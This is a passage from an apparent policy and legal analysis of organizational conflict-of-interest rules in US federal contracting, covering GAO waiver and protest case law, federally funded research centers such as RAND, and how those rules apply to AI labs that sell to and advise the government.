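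Later decisions reduced the requirements further. Special Operations Command waived possible conflicts involving Jacobs, an engineering company, after finding that none existed. LexBlog reports that GAO saw nothing wrong with this and did not require a reasonable investigation for the waiver to be valid. In February 2026, the protester MAG DS argued that an agency could not describe the extent of a conflict while denying that it existed. PubKGroup's *Can an Agency Waive Conflicts That Don't Exist?* reports that GAO disagreed and denied the protest. The requirement to describe the conflict now seems to add little if an official can meet it without finding out how serious the conflict is.

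Agencies can also issue a waiver after a protest has begun. The Transportation Security Administration did so when Accenture complained that Deloitte had non-public information from another order. SmallGovCon's *GAO Upholds Low Agency Bar to Waive OCI* reports that the agency issued the waiver after a discussion with GAO's attorneys and described the award in it as the backbone of the infrastructure it needed for its mission. In the Lockheed Martin case, the Air Force signed its waiver just before GAO's 100-day deadline for a decision. GAO was already prepared to reject the claims about conflicts, so it dismissed the challenge to the waiver.

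Going to court may not help, because a statute bars courts from hearing protests connected with task orders, which are orders placed under an existing contract. In *SRA International* (2014), the General Services Administration waived a possible conflict that it called "exceedingly remote and unsubstantiated", and the appeals court ordered the case dismissed under that statute (Justia, *SRA Int'l, Inc. v. United States*, 2014). For a waiver on a task order, the main outside review left is GAO's check of the paperwork.

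A waiver can end a protest without reducing any bias in the advice. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency dealt with this better than most after losing the first *Steel Point* protest. PubKGroup reports that the agency obtained a mitigation plan from Deloitte covering both the automation and cybersecurity contracts, found the plan acceptable, and added a waiver for any conflicts it might have missed. Other agencies should also obtain an acceptable mitigation plan where they can, and use a waiver only for what the plan leaves unresolved.

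### Defending the decision in a protest

A losing bidder can protest to the agency, GAO or the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government. GAO can only recommend a remedy, but agencies nearly always follow its recommendations. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, and three of its decisions between 2009 and 2011 made contracting officers' judgments about conflicts much harder to overturn.

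A bidder also has to object before the award if a conflict is obvious during the competition, or it loses the right to raise the conflict at the Court of Federal Claims. Venable's *Don't "Waive" Your OCI Protest Grounds Goodbye Through Untimely Filing* (2017) describes one such case, in which the court dismissed a protest by the Concourse Group.

#### Axiom and deference to the officer

The first of the three cases concerned Lockheed Martin's Tricare contract. Axiom, which had been doing the work, protested to GAO three times. The first two protests ended when the contracting officer agreed to analyze the conflict again, and GAO denied the third. Axiom then sued. The trial judge said she had "kind of lost confidence" in the officer and proposed that an Army audit agency report to the court each year on Lockheed's mitigation plan. The government refused, so she barred it from renewing the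 contract.

Judge Prost (2009), in *Axiom Resource Management, Inc. v. United States*, reversed that ruling. A court may overturn an officer's decision about a conflict only if the decision is arbitrary and capricious (roughly, it lacks a rational basis) or clearly breaks a rule. The court should normally use the record the agency had at the time of the decision. The trial judge had instead relied on statements from two former Tricare officials whom Axiom had found, and Prost noted that a decision is not unreasonable just because two witnesses disagree with it. The officer could also wait to address some conflicts over information until Lockheed bid on a related contract.

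#### PAI, Turner and "hard facts"

The phrase "hard facts", which lawyers associate with this line of cases, comes from a 1983 decision and does not appear in *Axiom*. Gajarsa applied it in *PAI* to a contract worth up to $95 million with the Energy Department office that transports nuclear weapons. The winner had teamed with Wackenhut, the incumbent contractor, and PAI argued that the team had inside information.

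Officials had prepared for this argument by publishing the old contract, a year of labor hours for each type of task, and a training calendar before the competition. After an earlier protest, the officer reviewed what the winner and Wackenhut had seen and found the information outdated, irrelevant to the sample tasks, or offset by what the agency had published. Gajarsa upheld the award. A protester needs hard facts to show an unfair advantage, and it is not enough that a company held the previous contract.

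The test mattered most in a dispute over an Army hospital at Fort Benning, Georgia. Turner Construction won the $333 million contract in September 2009. Its design subcontractor, Ellerbe Becket, accounted for about $5 million of the bid, or 1.5 percent. During the competition, Ellerbe Becket held intermittent merger talks with AECOM, which owned part of the team that wrote the Army's technical requirements. They merged a month after the award.

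GAO sustained a rival's protest. It found no credible evidence that AECOM had kept useful information from Ellerbe Becket, so it could not reasonably assume that Ellerbe Becket had received none. The Army canceled Turner's contract, but Turner sued and won it back.

Prost (2011), in *Turner Construction Co., Inc. v. United States*, agreed that GAO's recommendation had been irrational. Hard facts can show a potential conflict as well as an actual one, but GAO had shown only that unnamed people might have had access to unidentified information. The contracting officer had listed everything AECOM could have seen and found that it had no competitive use and that every bidder had received it.

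GAO and the court disagreed mainly about who had to prove what. GAO wanted proof that the information had not leaked, which the companies were best placed to provide, while the court required proof that specific information could have leaked, which a rival can seldom get. As a result, the officer's investigation now often decides the case. In *Turner*, the officer produced a 150-page report with 42 sworn declarations, nearly all of it after the rival had protested. Courts accept investigations done this late, but if this one had found a serious conflict, the Army would have learned of it only after awarding the contract.

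#### How often protests succeed

GAO reports each year how often protests succeed, but it gives no separate figure for conflict-of-interest protests. Lawyers expected fewer of those to succeed after *Axiom* and *Turner*. In Crowell & Moring's *GAO, Courts Give Agencies More Flexibility in OCI Rulings*, for example, Michael McGill of Hogan Lovells predicted a lower success rate for protests over an agency's decision not to exclude a competitor.

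Courts still dismiss weak claims quickly. When L3Harris complained that the government had hired one of the winner's former vice presidents, the Court of Federal Claims found that the allegations "barely rose to the level of innuendo", according to PubKGroup's *Protester Claimed Procurement Was Tainted by a Conflict*.

But agencies still lose protests when they overlook important facts. *GAO Sustains Organizational Conflict of Interest Protest of Veterans Affairs Task Order* (Inside Government Contracts, 2016) reports that in 2016 GAO sustained a protest by ASM Research because the Department of Veterans Affairs had not properly considered Booz Allen Hamilton's other orders under the same program. Most of the recent successful protests that Ward & Berry counted also involved inadequate reviews.

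Protests have more effect than a count of GAO's rulings would suggest. Axiom's first two protests and an earlier protest in the *PAI* dispute led agencies to redo their analysis without GAO ruling against them. In each dispute, though, the company that had won the contract kept it.

### Whether the rules drive out expertise

Critics complain that these rules exclude the people who know most. In a specialized market, the companies that understand a product are often the ones that make it. If advising means giving up sales, they will choose the sales, as Northgate probably would, and the agency will get its advice from a firm that knows less. Some waivers reflect the same concern. Bloomberg Government reports that the agency in the Jacobs case justified its waiver as a way to include an experienced contractor. Lawrence Prosen, a procurement lawyer, thought GAO's decision upholding that waiver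 might have been too favorable to the government.

The regulation already accommodates this complaint in several ways. Companies may produce the products they develop, officers should avoid needless delay and paperwork, and the approving official must consider the harm a restriction would do to bidders. Agencies can also get much of a manufacturer's knowledge without hiring it as an adviser, for example by asking several manufacturers for product data or comments on a draft. The border agency could have asked every detector maker what a fair test should measure, and at least one of Northgate's rivals would have mentioned how batteries perform in the cold.

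The sales of TASC and Lockheed's advisory unit also suggest that an advisory business can keep its expertise after it separates from a manufacturer, at least for a time. It is less certain that the expertise lasts, because engineers who no longer work alongside a production line may gradually lose touch with what is practical.

The complaint is strongest when only a few companies understand a technology, all of them sell it, and their advice is too closely tied to their products to divide into tasks. In that case, reassigning tasks won't work, and a strict exclusion could leave the agency with poor advice or none. A waiver may be the best choice if it states what the adviser stands to gain and the agency gets a second opinion from a competitor with different interests. An agency that keeps needing such waivers should hire its own experts, even if that takes several years.

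## What impartiality requires of federally funded research centers

An agency that wants expert advice from someone who isn't also a seller can sometimes get it from a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which a private organization runs under a long-term agreement with a sponsoring agency. An ordinary contractor may have an organizational conflict of interest as long as officials resolve or waive it, but an FFRDC must be free of such conflicts.

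The first centers date from the Second World War, when the government needed scientists it could not easily hire under its own pay rules. The Congressional Research Service report *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026) counts 41 centers and 12 sponsoring agencies. The federal government paid for 98.4 percent of the $31.8 billion the centers spent on research and development in fiscal 2025, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*.

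Most federal funding for these centers goes to laboratories such as Los Alamos. The ten centers that mainly produce studies and advice accounted for less than 3 percent of the total in fiscal 2024, by Gallo's figures for each center. Another five do systems engineering, including the one the Aerospace Corporation runs for the Air Force. The same impartiality rules apply to all of these centers.

### Access in exchange for independence

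Under the model text that agencies have been adopting since 2025 for *Part 35* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a center meets a long-term research need that neither agency staff nor other contractors could meet as effectively. To do this work, it gets special access to government employees, facilities and data, including proprietary information from the government's suppliers.

Suppliers have good reason to worry about that access, since an adviser could study a missile maker's designs and later bid against it. An ordinary adviser has to sign a confidentiality agreement with each company whose information it sees, as in the FAR's laser example, but a study of defense costs might draw on data from hundreds of companies. In December 2017 the Defense Department began a three-year pilot program that spared centers from asking each company for permission. HSToday reports that six of the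 department's ten centers enrolled 33 projects. Officials and center staff told GAO that the simpler process made it feasible to use the data, although the department had no plan to evaluate the pilot.

In return for this access, a center must:

- conduct its business in a way that suits its special relationship with the government;
- operate in the public interest, with objectivity and independence;
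- be free of organizational conflicts of interest;
- fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor.

The duty to disclose is much broader than McKinsey's promise to report conflicts to the FDA. A center has to disclose its affairs to its sponsor whether or not it sees a problem in them, so the sponsor can judge for itself.

The third duty is stricter than subpart 9.5 because the subpart's waiver power doesn't cover the rules on centers, and those rules have no waiver of their own. They also don't define "free" for an organization with thousands of employees and a parent that has other clients, so sponsors have to do that in their agreements and policies.

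### The sponsor's tasks in order

#### Showing the need

Before setting up a center, an agency must verify that existing sources cannot effectively meet its need. It must publish a notice at least 90 days ahead and ask for comments, unless a law requires the center. It must also notify the White House science office, set cost controls, and define the center's mission clearly enough to separate its work from work that other contractors should do. The agency head must approve the decision.

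Contractors often dispute the claim that only the centers can do this work. Gallo cites the Professional Services Council, the contractors' trade association, which argued in 2012 that the 2009 weapons acquisition act had produced a sizable number of independent engineering companies. Manufacturers did sell advisory firms such as TASC because of the act, which supports that argument. The Defense Business Board, a panel of business leaders that advises the Defense Department, agreed in 2016 that companies could supply most of the technical services once available only from centers. It still saw sound reasons to use centers in many cases, including avoiding conflicts and protecting competitors' confidential information. A sponsor choosing between a company and a center should therefore compare their clients and owners as well as their technical skills.

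The sponsor must also have enough expertise available to evaluate the center's work objectively. The border agency, which has no detector experts, would fail this test. It could instead give the work to an existing center, if that center's sponsor allowed it and the work fitted the center's mission.

The Defense Department has less freedom to create centers. It must report to Congress and wait 60 days before spending money on a center that did not exist before June 2, 1986. According to Gallo, every defense appropriations act since 1993 has also barred the department from establishing new centers.

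#### Writing the agreement

The sponsor and the center then sign an agreement, for a term of no more than five years. Either the agreement or the agency's own policies must cover at least:

- the center's purpose;
- how the relationship would end, and who would own the assets;
- what happens to retained earnings;
- the ban on competing with other organizations;
- whether the center may accept outside work.

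A precise statement of purpose makes the other terms easier to enforce. If a center's purpose in the agreement is only to "support national security", almost any task fits, and the sponsor has no clear basis for refusing work that a private company could do or that might create a conflict.

#### Banning competition with private firms

A center may not compete with other organizations for federal contracts, except contracts to operate a center. This removes most of the danger of biased ground rules, because a center that helps write requirements cannot bid to meet them. A center may still answer an agency's requests for information unless its sponsor objects.

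A center could still gain if an agency gave it later work without competition. In 2015 Congress told the Defense Department to review whether its technical advisers, including centers, gained an unfair advantage from such noncompetitive orders. DARPA, the department's advanced research agency, addresses one version of the problem by barring a center from serving as its support contractor while also doing research for it (DARPA 2022).

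#### Limiting outside work

The agreement must state whether a center may work for anyone besides its sponsor. If outside work is allowed, the agreement must set the procedures for it and identify which kinds of clients are acceptable. A center may work for other federal agencies only when the work is not otherwise available from the private sector.

The centers spent $501 million from nonfederal sources on research in fiscal 2025, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. Businesses supplied $256.7 million of that and nonprofits $44 million. These are small shares of a $31.8 billion total, but even a small payment can create a conflict if it comes from a company whose products the center evaluates. To judge that risk, a sponsor needs the names of the companies and a description of the work, not just the percentage.

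Congress also limits how much work the Defense Department's centers can do for the department by setting a yearly ceiling on staff time. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)* gives the ceiling as 6,053 staff-years, including 1,148 for study centers. Sponsors usually ask for far more than the ceiling allows. Work for other agencies doesn't count toward it, so a center that wants to grow has a reason to look for clients outside the department.

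#### Barring quantity production

A center may not manufacture products in quantity unless legislation authorizes it. A laboratory can develop a new sensor and build a prototype, but a company has to make the thousands that the agency buys. The Air Force similarly kept Ramo-Wooldridge out of missile hardware in the 1950s. Without production revenue, a center has much less reason to recommend its own design over a competitor's, though its engineers may still prefer the one they worked on.

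#### Reviewing the center before renewal

A sponsor can renew a center for up to five years at a time. Before each renewal, it must review whether it still needs the center and whether other sources could do the work. It must also assess the center's cost and effectiveness, including its ability to stay objective and independent, and confirm that the center still meets the conditions for creating one. The head of the agency then decides whether to continue the center; if not, the agency can transfer it to another sponsor or phase it out.

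Agencies rarely replace the organization that runs a center. Battelle has operated the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory under the same contract since 1964. The Federal Acquisition Regulation encourages long relationships because they attract good staff and let a center learn what its sponsor needs, but they also make it harder for a sponsor to threaten to leave. The Energy Department estimated in 2009 that a competition took about 18 months and cost each bidder between $3 million and $5 million. The department replaced the operator of Los Alamos in 2018 after safety problems, but the University of California was a partner in both the old operator and the new one.

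### Centers with commercial parents

The competition ban applies to the center, not to the parent organization that runs it or the parent's other subsidiaries. The parent may be a university, a nonprofit or an industrial firm, as long as the center is autonomous or an identifiable, separate unit.

Subsidiaries of large government contractors run some of the centers. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026) shows that a Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia National Laboratories, which spends more on research than any other center. A Leidos subsidiary runs the government's cancer research laboratory in Frederick, Maryland.

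This arrangement is hard to reconcile with *Aetna*, in which GAO treated affiliates as one company. If Sandia compared a Honeywell component with a rival's, being a separate unit would not make its comparison impartial. The sponsor should list the parent's products in the agreement and bar the center from evaluating them or competing products.

### How the 2025 text changed the rules

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Master list of FFRDC's* (2026) shows that the published regulation still has the older rules in section 35.017. The 2025 model text moves them to subpart 35.4. Most of the changes simplify the language, but a few could affect a sponsor's decisions.

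| Subject | Published section 35.017 | 2025 model text |
|---|---|---|
| Using special access to compete with the private sector | "Not the Government's intent" | Centers "must not" do it |
| What the competition ban covers | Responses to a federal request for proposal | Competition for federal contracts |
| The parent organization | Sponsors do not have to apply the ban to it | The ban does not apply to it |
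| Examples of possible outside clients | Include for-profit organizations | Do not include them |

The first two changes make the rules on centers stricter. In the older Federal Acquisition Regulation, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* states a policy on privileged access that a center could breach without clearly violating a rule. The older ban on competing, in *Sponsoring agreements*, left some doubt about whether it covered competitions that did not begin with a request for proposal.

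The new wording on parent organizations could weaken the rules. Under the old wording, a sponsor could clearly extend the ban to a center's parent. A parent could now argue that the regulation exempts it. The better reading is that sponsors can still restrict a parent's other work, because the new text lets them add provisions as needed and still requires the center to be free of conflicts of interest. An officer who wants such a restriction should state it separately, as a measure against those conflicts.

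Dropping for-profit organizations from the list probably doesn't prohibit work for them, since the list only gives examples. But a laboratory that does a lot of work for companies should make sure its agreement expressly allows that work.

Defense contracting officers have used the new text of Part 35 since February 1, 2026, under the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* (2026). FAR Case 2026-006, one of the September 2026 proposals, covers Part 35 and two other parts, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. The proposal is not yet binding, so agencies should keep using the text they have adopted.

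### The Defense Department's stricter rules

The Defense Department's instruction *DoD Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Program* (2018) closes some of the gaps in the FAR. It defines a center's parent as a nonprofit or educational institution, so a company could not be the parent of a Defense Department center, as Honeywell is of Sandia, an Energy Department laboratory. The department's centers may not do commercial work, and their sponsors must prevent perceived conflicts of interest as well as real ones.

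#### Limits on the parent

The instruction also restricts what the parent does outside the center. The parent may work for public bodies and nonprofits, but the department does not normally allow work for companies. If the sponsor makes an exception, the work must not be exclusive to one company and must benefit the center's mission. Whoever the client is, the parent's outside work may not:

- duplicate or compete with the center's core work;
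- undermine the center's independence or credibility through an actual or perceived conflict;
- detract from the center's performance;
- come from an unfair use of the center or its information.

Universities that run defense centers, such as Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University, have the most freedom of any parent organization to work for industry and the weakest duty to report that work. To protect academic freedom, they do not have to disclose activities unrelated to the center. The department can close the center if those activities conflict with its public purpose, but it may not hear about them.

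#### Limits on staff and trustees

Every parent must have a conflict policy for the whole organization, an ethics office, regular training and an audit program. It must report each conflict to the sponsor and the contracting officer as soon as it identifies one, and send a yearly list of the conflicts and how it handled each one.

People who can influence findings, including executives, trustees, consultants and subcontractors' employees, must file a yearly statement of their financial interests. They must disclose any holding worth more than $15,000 in a single company, not counting diversified mutual funds. Someone with $14,000 in each of four missile makers could leave all four off the form. A parent organization may instead check for conflicts each time it assigns someone to a task, which should work better if the check covers smaller holdings.

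A separate rule, in the DFARS's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, bars the Defense Department from funding a center if one of its directors or trustees also sits on the board of a for-profit defense contractor, unless the department has approved the center's conflict policy for board members. In practice, the rule mainly gives centers a reason to get their policies approved.

### How well sponsors check compliance

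Federal auditors have found that centers generally have the required policies. They have found less evidence that sponsors check whether the policies work.

In October 2008 GAO reported that the Defense and Energy departments already had policies on the personal conflicts of center staff. It told the departments of Homeland Security and Health and Human Services to revise theirs to cover center employees who could influence research findings or agency decisions. Both agreed. Until then, an employee of one of their centers might have influenced an agency decision without any rule that specifically covered this.

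GAO's *Federal Research*, a report from December 2019, examined the Defense Department's five study centers and found that all of them had conflict policies containing key elements of the department's instruction. Three of the five belong to RAND and share one policy, so the finding covers only three policies. GAO also learned how the centers apply them:

- RAND checks for conflicts task by task, because its staff don't know in advance which projects they will join.
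- The Institute for Defense Analyses screens staff at the start of each project for ties to companies in the field, and may waive a holding below $15,000.
- CNA, which runs the Navy's center, blocks employees from its timecard system, and so from their pay, until they finish ethics training.

RAND described two cases it had resolved. One employee inherited stock in the middle of a project and sold it. Another had a spouse who worked commercially in the area of a project, and RAND took the employee off the project. These remedies are sensible, but GAO's account of them comes from the centers' own representatives, and both cases involve conflicts of individuals rather than of the parent organization.

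The periodic reviews have a similar weakness. Sponsors measure performance largely by surveying the officials who ordered the work. Those officials can judge whether a study was useful and on time, but they might also give a high score to a biased study that supported their plans. For its 2015 review of RAND's Project Air Force, the Air Force highlighted 28 projects as evidence of the center's value. An Air Force official told GAO that RAND had collected those examples.

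The Defense Department's central research office, which must approve each review, may get little information about the centers between reviews. GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022) found that department policy did not expressly require sponsors to send the office performance information every year, and that some sponsors had resisted its requests for other data, such as spending on individual projects. The department agreed to change the policy, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in June 2025.

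Other agencies' reviews of their centers have also had gaps. NASA's inspector general found in 2009 that the agency had not assessed possible competitors for running the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, as the FAR required. In 2024 GAO criticized the Department of Homeland Security for not understanding the risks of relying on incomplete survey responses about its centers. A sponsor that skips parts of its review is less likely to notice a conflict of interest, though neither finding shows that a center gave biased advice.

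### RAND's outside money for AI research

RAND, a nonprofit policy research organization, is a good test of these rules because it runs four centers and also accepts money from private donors. Three of its centers serve the Defense Department and one serves the Department of Homeland Security. Together they spent about $235 million in federal research money in fiscal 2024, according to Gallo's figures.

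In 2023 RAND received more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. Critics objected that a donor with strong views on AI risk was paying an organization that helped write the rules. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic, one of the labs the order could affect.

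RAND defended its role as part of its mission to inform policymakers. To address concerns about funders, it prints a general statement in its publications that it screens projects for conflicts, discloses who paid for published research and reviews its work for quality. Disclosure lets readers take the funding into account, but it doesn't remove a funder's influence over which questions get studied.

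The rules on federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) apply only indirectly to grants that RAND receives for work outside its centers. The 2025 text requires a center to disclose its affairs "as an FFRDC", and these grants are the affairs of RAND, the parent organization. The defense instruction allows parents to work for nonprofits, and whether a client is allowed depends on what kind of organization it is, not on what its donors own. A grant from Anthropic would normally have been prohibited, while a grant from a philanthropy whose main donor held a stake in Anthropic was allowed.

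The instruction's ban on perceived conflicts gives a sponsor its best basis for acting. If the Air Force asked Project Air Force to compare AI models, it should find out whether the same researchers also worked on donor-funded AI projects, and whether those donors had invested in any of the models' developers. If so, it could ask for different researchers or give the comparison to a center whose parent has no such donors. The second option would also address RAND's own interest.

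RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was also one of the first members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. He left the trust in December 2023, and Anthropic said he did so to preempt potential conflicts with RAND's policy work.

The more specific defense rules might not have required him to leave. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, so he had no shares to report, and the rule on boards covers only a defense contractor's own directors or trustees. The instruction's general definition of a personal conflict is broader and includes anyone in a position to influence findings whom others might perceive as lacking objectivity. The head of a research organization who helps choose an AI lab's directors fits that description. Leaving the trust ended that conflict but did not affect the questions about RAND's donors.

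## Which dealings between AI labs and government the rules reach

AI labs have made no promise of independence like the one RAND has made to its sponsors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all sold models to federal agencies since 2025, and labs also advise officials on how dangerous such models are and how to test and buy them. Subpart 9.5 covers only part of this activity because it applies to contracts, and labs deal with the government in many other ways.

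### What the four labs sell

In June 2025 the Defense Department signed an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. The following month, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same ceiling. Actual spending can be far lower. The department committed just under $2 million when it signed with OpenAI.

These awards are other transaction agreements, which are legally binding but are not procurement contracts, although the CDAO called them "contract awards". Anthropic described its own award as a two-year prototype other transaction agreement.

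Civilian agencies can buy from the labs through the General Services Administration (GSA). In August and September 2025, GSA negotiated prices of $1 or less per agency under OneGov, which seeks a single discount for the whole government. The program is still growing. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) reports a deal with a Maryland software firm that runs until September 2028.

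| Lab | Defense agreement | Price through GSA | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $200 million, June 2025 | $1 per agency for ChatGPT Enterprise, for a year from August 2025 | Agreed in February 2026 to supply classified networks |
| Anthropic | Up to $200 million, July 2025 | $1 per agency for Claude, from August 2025 | Excluded from defense systems in March 2026 |
| Google | Up to $200 million, July 2025 | $0.47 per agency for Gemini for Government, through 2026 | In December 2025, Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's internal AI platform |
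| xAI | Up to $200 million, July 2025 | $0.42 per agency for Grok, for 18 months from September 2025 | Became part of SpaceX, a large government contractor, in February 2026 |

The GSA prices are a poor measure of what a lab has at stake. Suppose an agency with 50,000 employees gets a chatbot for $1, and its staff come to depend on it. If the lab later charges $20 a month per employee, the agency will pay $12 million a year. A contracting officer who asks whether the lab's advice could affect the lab's income should use the $12 million figure. In *Aetna*, GAO likewise looked at how much money the adviser's affiliate stood to receive.

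A lab's interests can also extend beyond its own models. An officer reviewing xAI now has to consider SpaceX's contracts too, because the rules take affiliates' interests into account. Google owns a minority stake in Anthropic, so it could gain from a recommendation to buy Claude. Some labs sell to agencies through other companies. Anthropic, for example, has supplied Claude through Amazon's cloud service and the software company Palantir. A clause that barred a lab only from selling directly to an agency would not cover those sales.

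### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's position changed most in 2026, for reasons unrelated to conflicts of interest. Its terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department in January to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept a similar term, and the company refused.

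On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump had also told civilian agencies to stop using them, and GSA had ended its OneGov deal with the company.

Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California found over the summer that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case under a different law. The majority held that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to block uses the department considered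 authorized.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive branch. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it for defense work. Civilian buyers should check GSA's current listings, which the litigation may have affected.

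The exclusion limits what Anthropic may sell to the Defense Department, but it does not stop the company from advising officials. Anthropic still has a stake in its advice on military AI, because it competes with the department's suppliers in other markets and would gain if the department changed its policy.

### How other transaction agreements differ

Congress created other transactions so agencies could work with companies unwilling to accept the usual procurement rules. 10 U.S.C. 4022 lets the Defense Department use them for prototypes under certain conditions, such as significant participation by a company that does little traditional defense business. Since the FAR generally doesn't apply to these agreements, subpart 9.5 doesn't either. No rule requires the official who signs one to look for organizational conflicts of interest or resolve them before award.

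The department can still write conflict terms into the agreement. It could require a lab to disclose its other clients, or bar it from evaluating competitors' models. The lab would have to comply because it had agreed to the terms, and the department's remedies would depend on the agreement.

Congress specified that defense prototype agreements count as procurements under the Procurement Integrity Act. The act prohibits officials from leaking bids and source selection information, and companies from knowingly obtaining them. A lab that got a competitor's bid from an official could therefore break the law even without a FAR contract. The act does not address biased advice.

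That gap matters because the 2025 agreements combine advice with sales. The CDAO said it wanted to use the labs' "technology and talent" to develop agentic workflows, in which AI systems carry out series of tasks with little supervision. If a lab's engineers help decide which military tasks suit such a system, they may be recommending work for their own model, much as Deloitte could have recommended its own automation tools to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. GAO could review Deloitte's conflict because that agency used a procurement contract.

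A prototype can also lead to a much larger purchase. The department may award follow-on production work without another competition if it chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeded. It can use either an other transaction agreement or a FAR contract. If it uses a FAR contract, subpart 9.5 applies, and the contracting officer should consider what the lab learned and recommended during the prototype. By then the department may already depend on the lab's product, and excluding the lab would be costly.

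#### Protesting an agreement

A competitor has few ways to challenge a conflict of interest in an other transaction agreement. GAO generally does not review the award of these agreements, but if a protester objects in time, it will decide whether the agency had the authority to use one instead of a procurement contract.

In 2018, GAO upheld a protest by the software company Oracle that the Army lacked authority to give REAN Cloud, a cloud computing company, a production agreement that followed a prototype agreement. GAO ruled for Oracle because the prototype agreement had not provided for follow-on production and the prototype was not yet complete. If Oracle had accepted the Army's authority and complained only that REAN Cloud's advice was biased, GAO would not have reviewed the protest.

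The Court of Federal Claims may go further, though its judges have disagreed about its power. The statute lets the court hear objections connected with an actual or proposed procurement. In 2019 it held that it could not hear SpaceX's complaint about the Air Force's rocket development agreements, because the agreements were separate from the later purchase of launches. In *Hydraulics International* (2022), a different judge agreed to hear a protest over Army prototypes because they could lead to a production purchase, but then ruled for the Army.

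A lab challenging a competitor's prototype agreement would therefore have a better chance if the agreement provided for production. The lab would still have to explain, without relying on subpart 9.5, why a conflict made the award unlawful.

### The ways labs advise

Labs advise the government under contracts, through formal bodies, and in public. A lab could use any of these routes to recommend, for example, that agencies test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons, but different rules would apply to each route.

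| Route | Does subpart 9.5 apply? | What else applies |
|---|---|---|
| Paid advice under a procurement contract | Yes | The contract's own clauses |
| Paid advice under an other transaction agreement | No | The agreement's terms and, for defense prototypes, the Procurement Integrity Act |
| Testing agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No, unless the center is buying a service | The agreement's terms and trade secret law |
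| Seat on an advisory committee | No | The Federal Advisory Committee Act, and for some members the criminal conflict statute |
| Service as a part-time official or reservist | No | The criminal conflict statute |
| Reply to a public request for comment | No | Usually no conflict rule |
| Private meeting with officials | No | Lobbying disclosure, if the lab meets the thresholds |
| Published proposal | No | Nothing |

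#### Paid consulting

Subpart 9.5 clearly applies when an agency hires a lab to advise it under a procurement contract. If GSA paid OpenAI to write the requirements for a government chatbot, the ban on companies supplying products they have specified could keep OpenAI from competing to supply that chatbot. If GSA paid OpenAI to compare chatbots, OpenAI would be judging its own product.

A nominal price does not exempt a contract from the rules. The FAR defines a contract as a relationship that obliges the seller to provide something and the buyer to pay for it, and $1 is a payment. A contracting officer should also check whether a software order includes advisory help, such as engineers who recommend further uses for the product. Those recommendations deserve the same scrutiny as advice from a consulting firm.

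#### Testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency and tests AI models for national security risks. In August 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under these agreements, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their release, work with the companies on ways to evaluate risks, and give them feedback on safety.

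Subpart 9.5 doesn't apply to these agreements because they are not purchases. The standards agency also uses cooperative research and development agreements, which by statute are not procurement contracts. The law that authorizes those agreements requires agencies to review their conflict standards for their own employees but sets no equivalent standard for the companies. Under trade secret law, officials can face criminal penalties for unauthorized disclosure of what labs show them.

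The conflict is less obvious than Northgate's because the lab is usually the one being tested. It becomes more serious if the lab also helps design the tests. The center's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, compared its models with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A lab that suggested how to measure a risk could influence its competitors' scores as well as its own, without writing a specification for any purchase. If an agency later used those scores to choose a supplier, the contracting officer for that purchase would be the first official with a duty under subpart 9.5 to consider the lab's role.

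#### Advisory committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups that agencies set up or use to get collective advice, if the groups include outsiders. A committee must have a charter and a federal official to oversee it, and its members must be "fairly balanced" in their points of view. Most meetings and records are open to the public.

This approach allows members to have conflicts and relies on balanced membership and public disclosure to limit their effect. An Anthropic executive may argue for a testing requirement that would help the company, as long as other members can object and the public can see who said what. The act does not restrict what the company may sell afterwards.

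Members' personal duties depend on how the agency appoints them. Members chosen for their own expert judgment usually serve as special government employees, who work for the government no more than 130 days a year and are subject to the criminal conflict-of-interest statute. Representatives speak for an outside group or industry, and the statute does not cover them. An agency that wants a lab's corporate position can therefore appoint the lab's chief executive as a representative and avoid the stricter rules. This is reasonable if everyone understands that the executive is speaking for the company.

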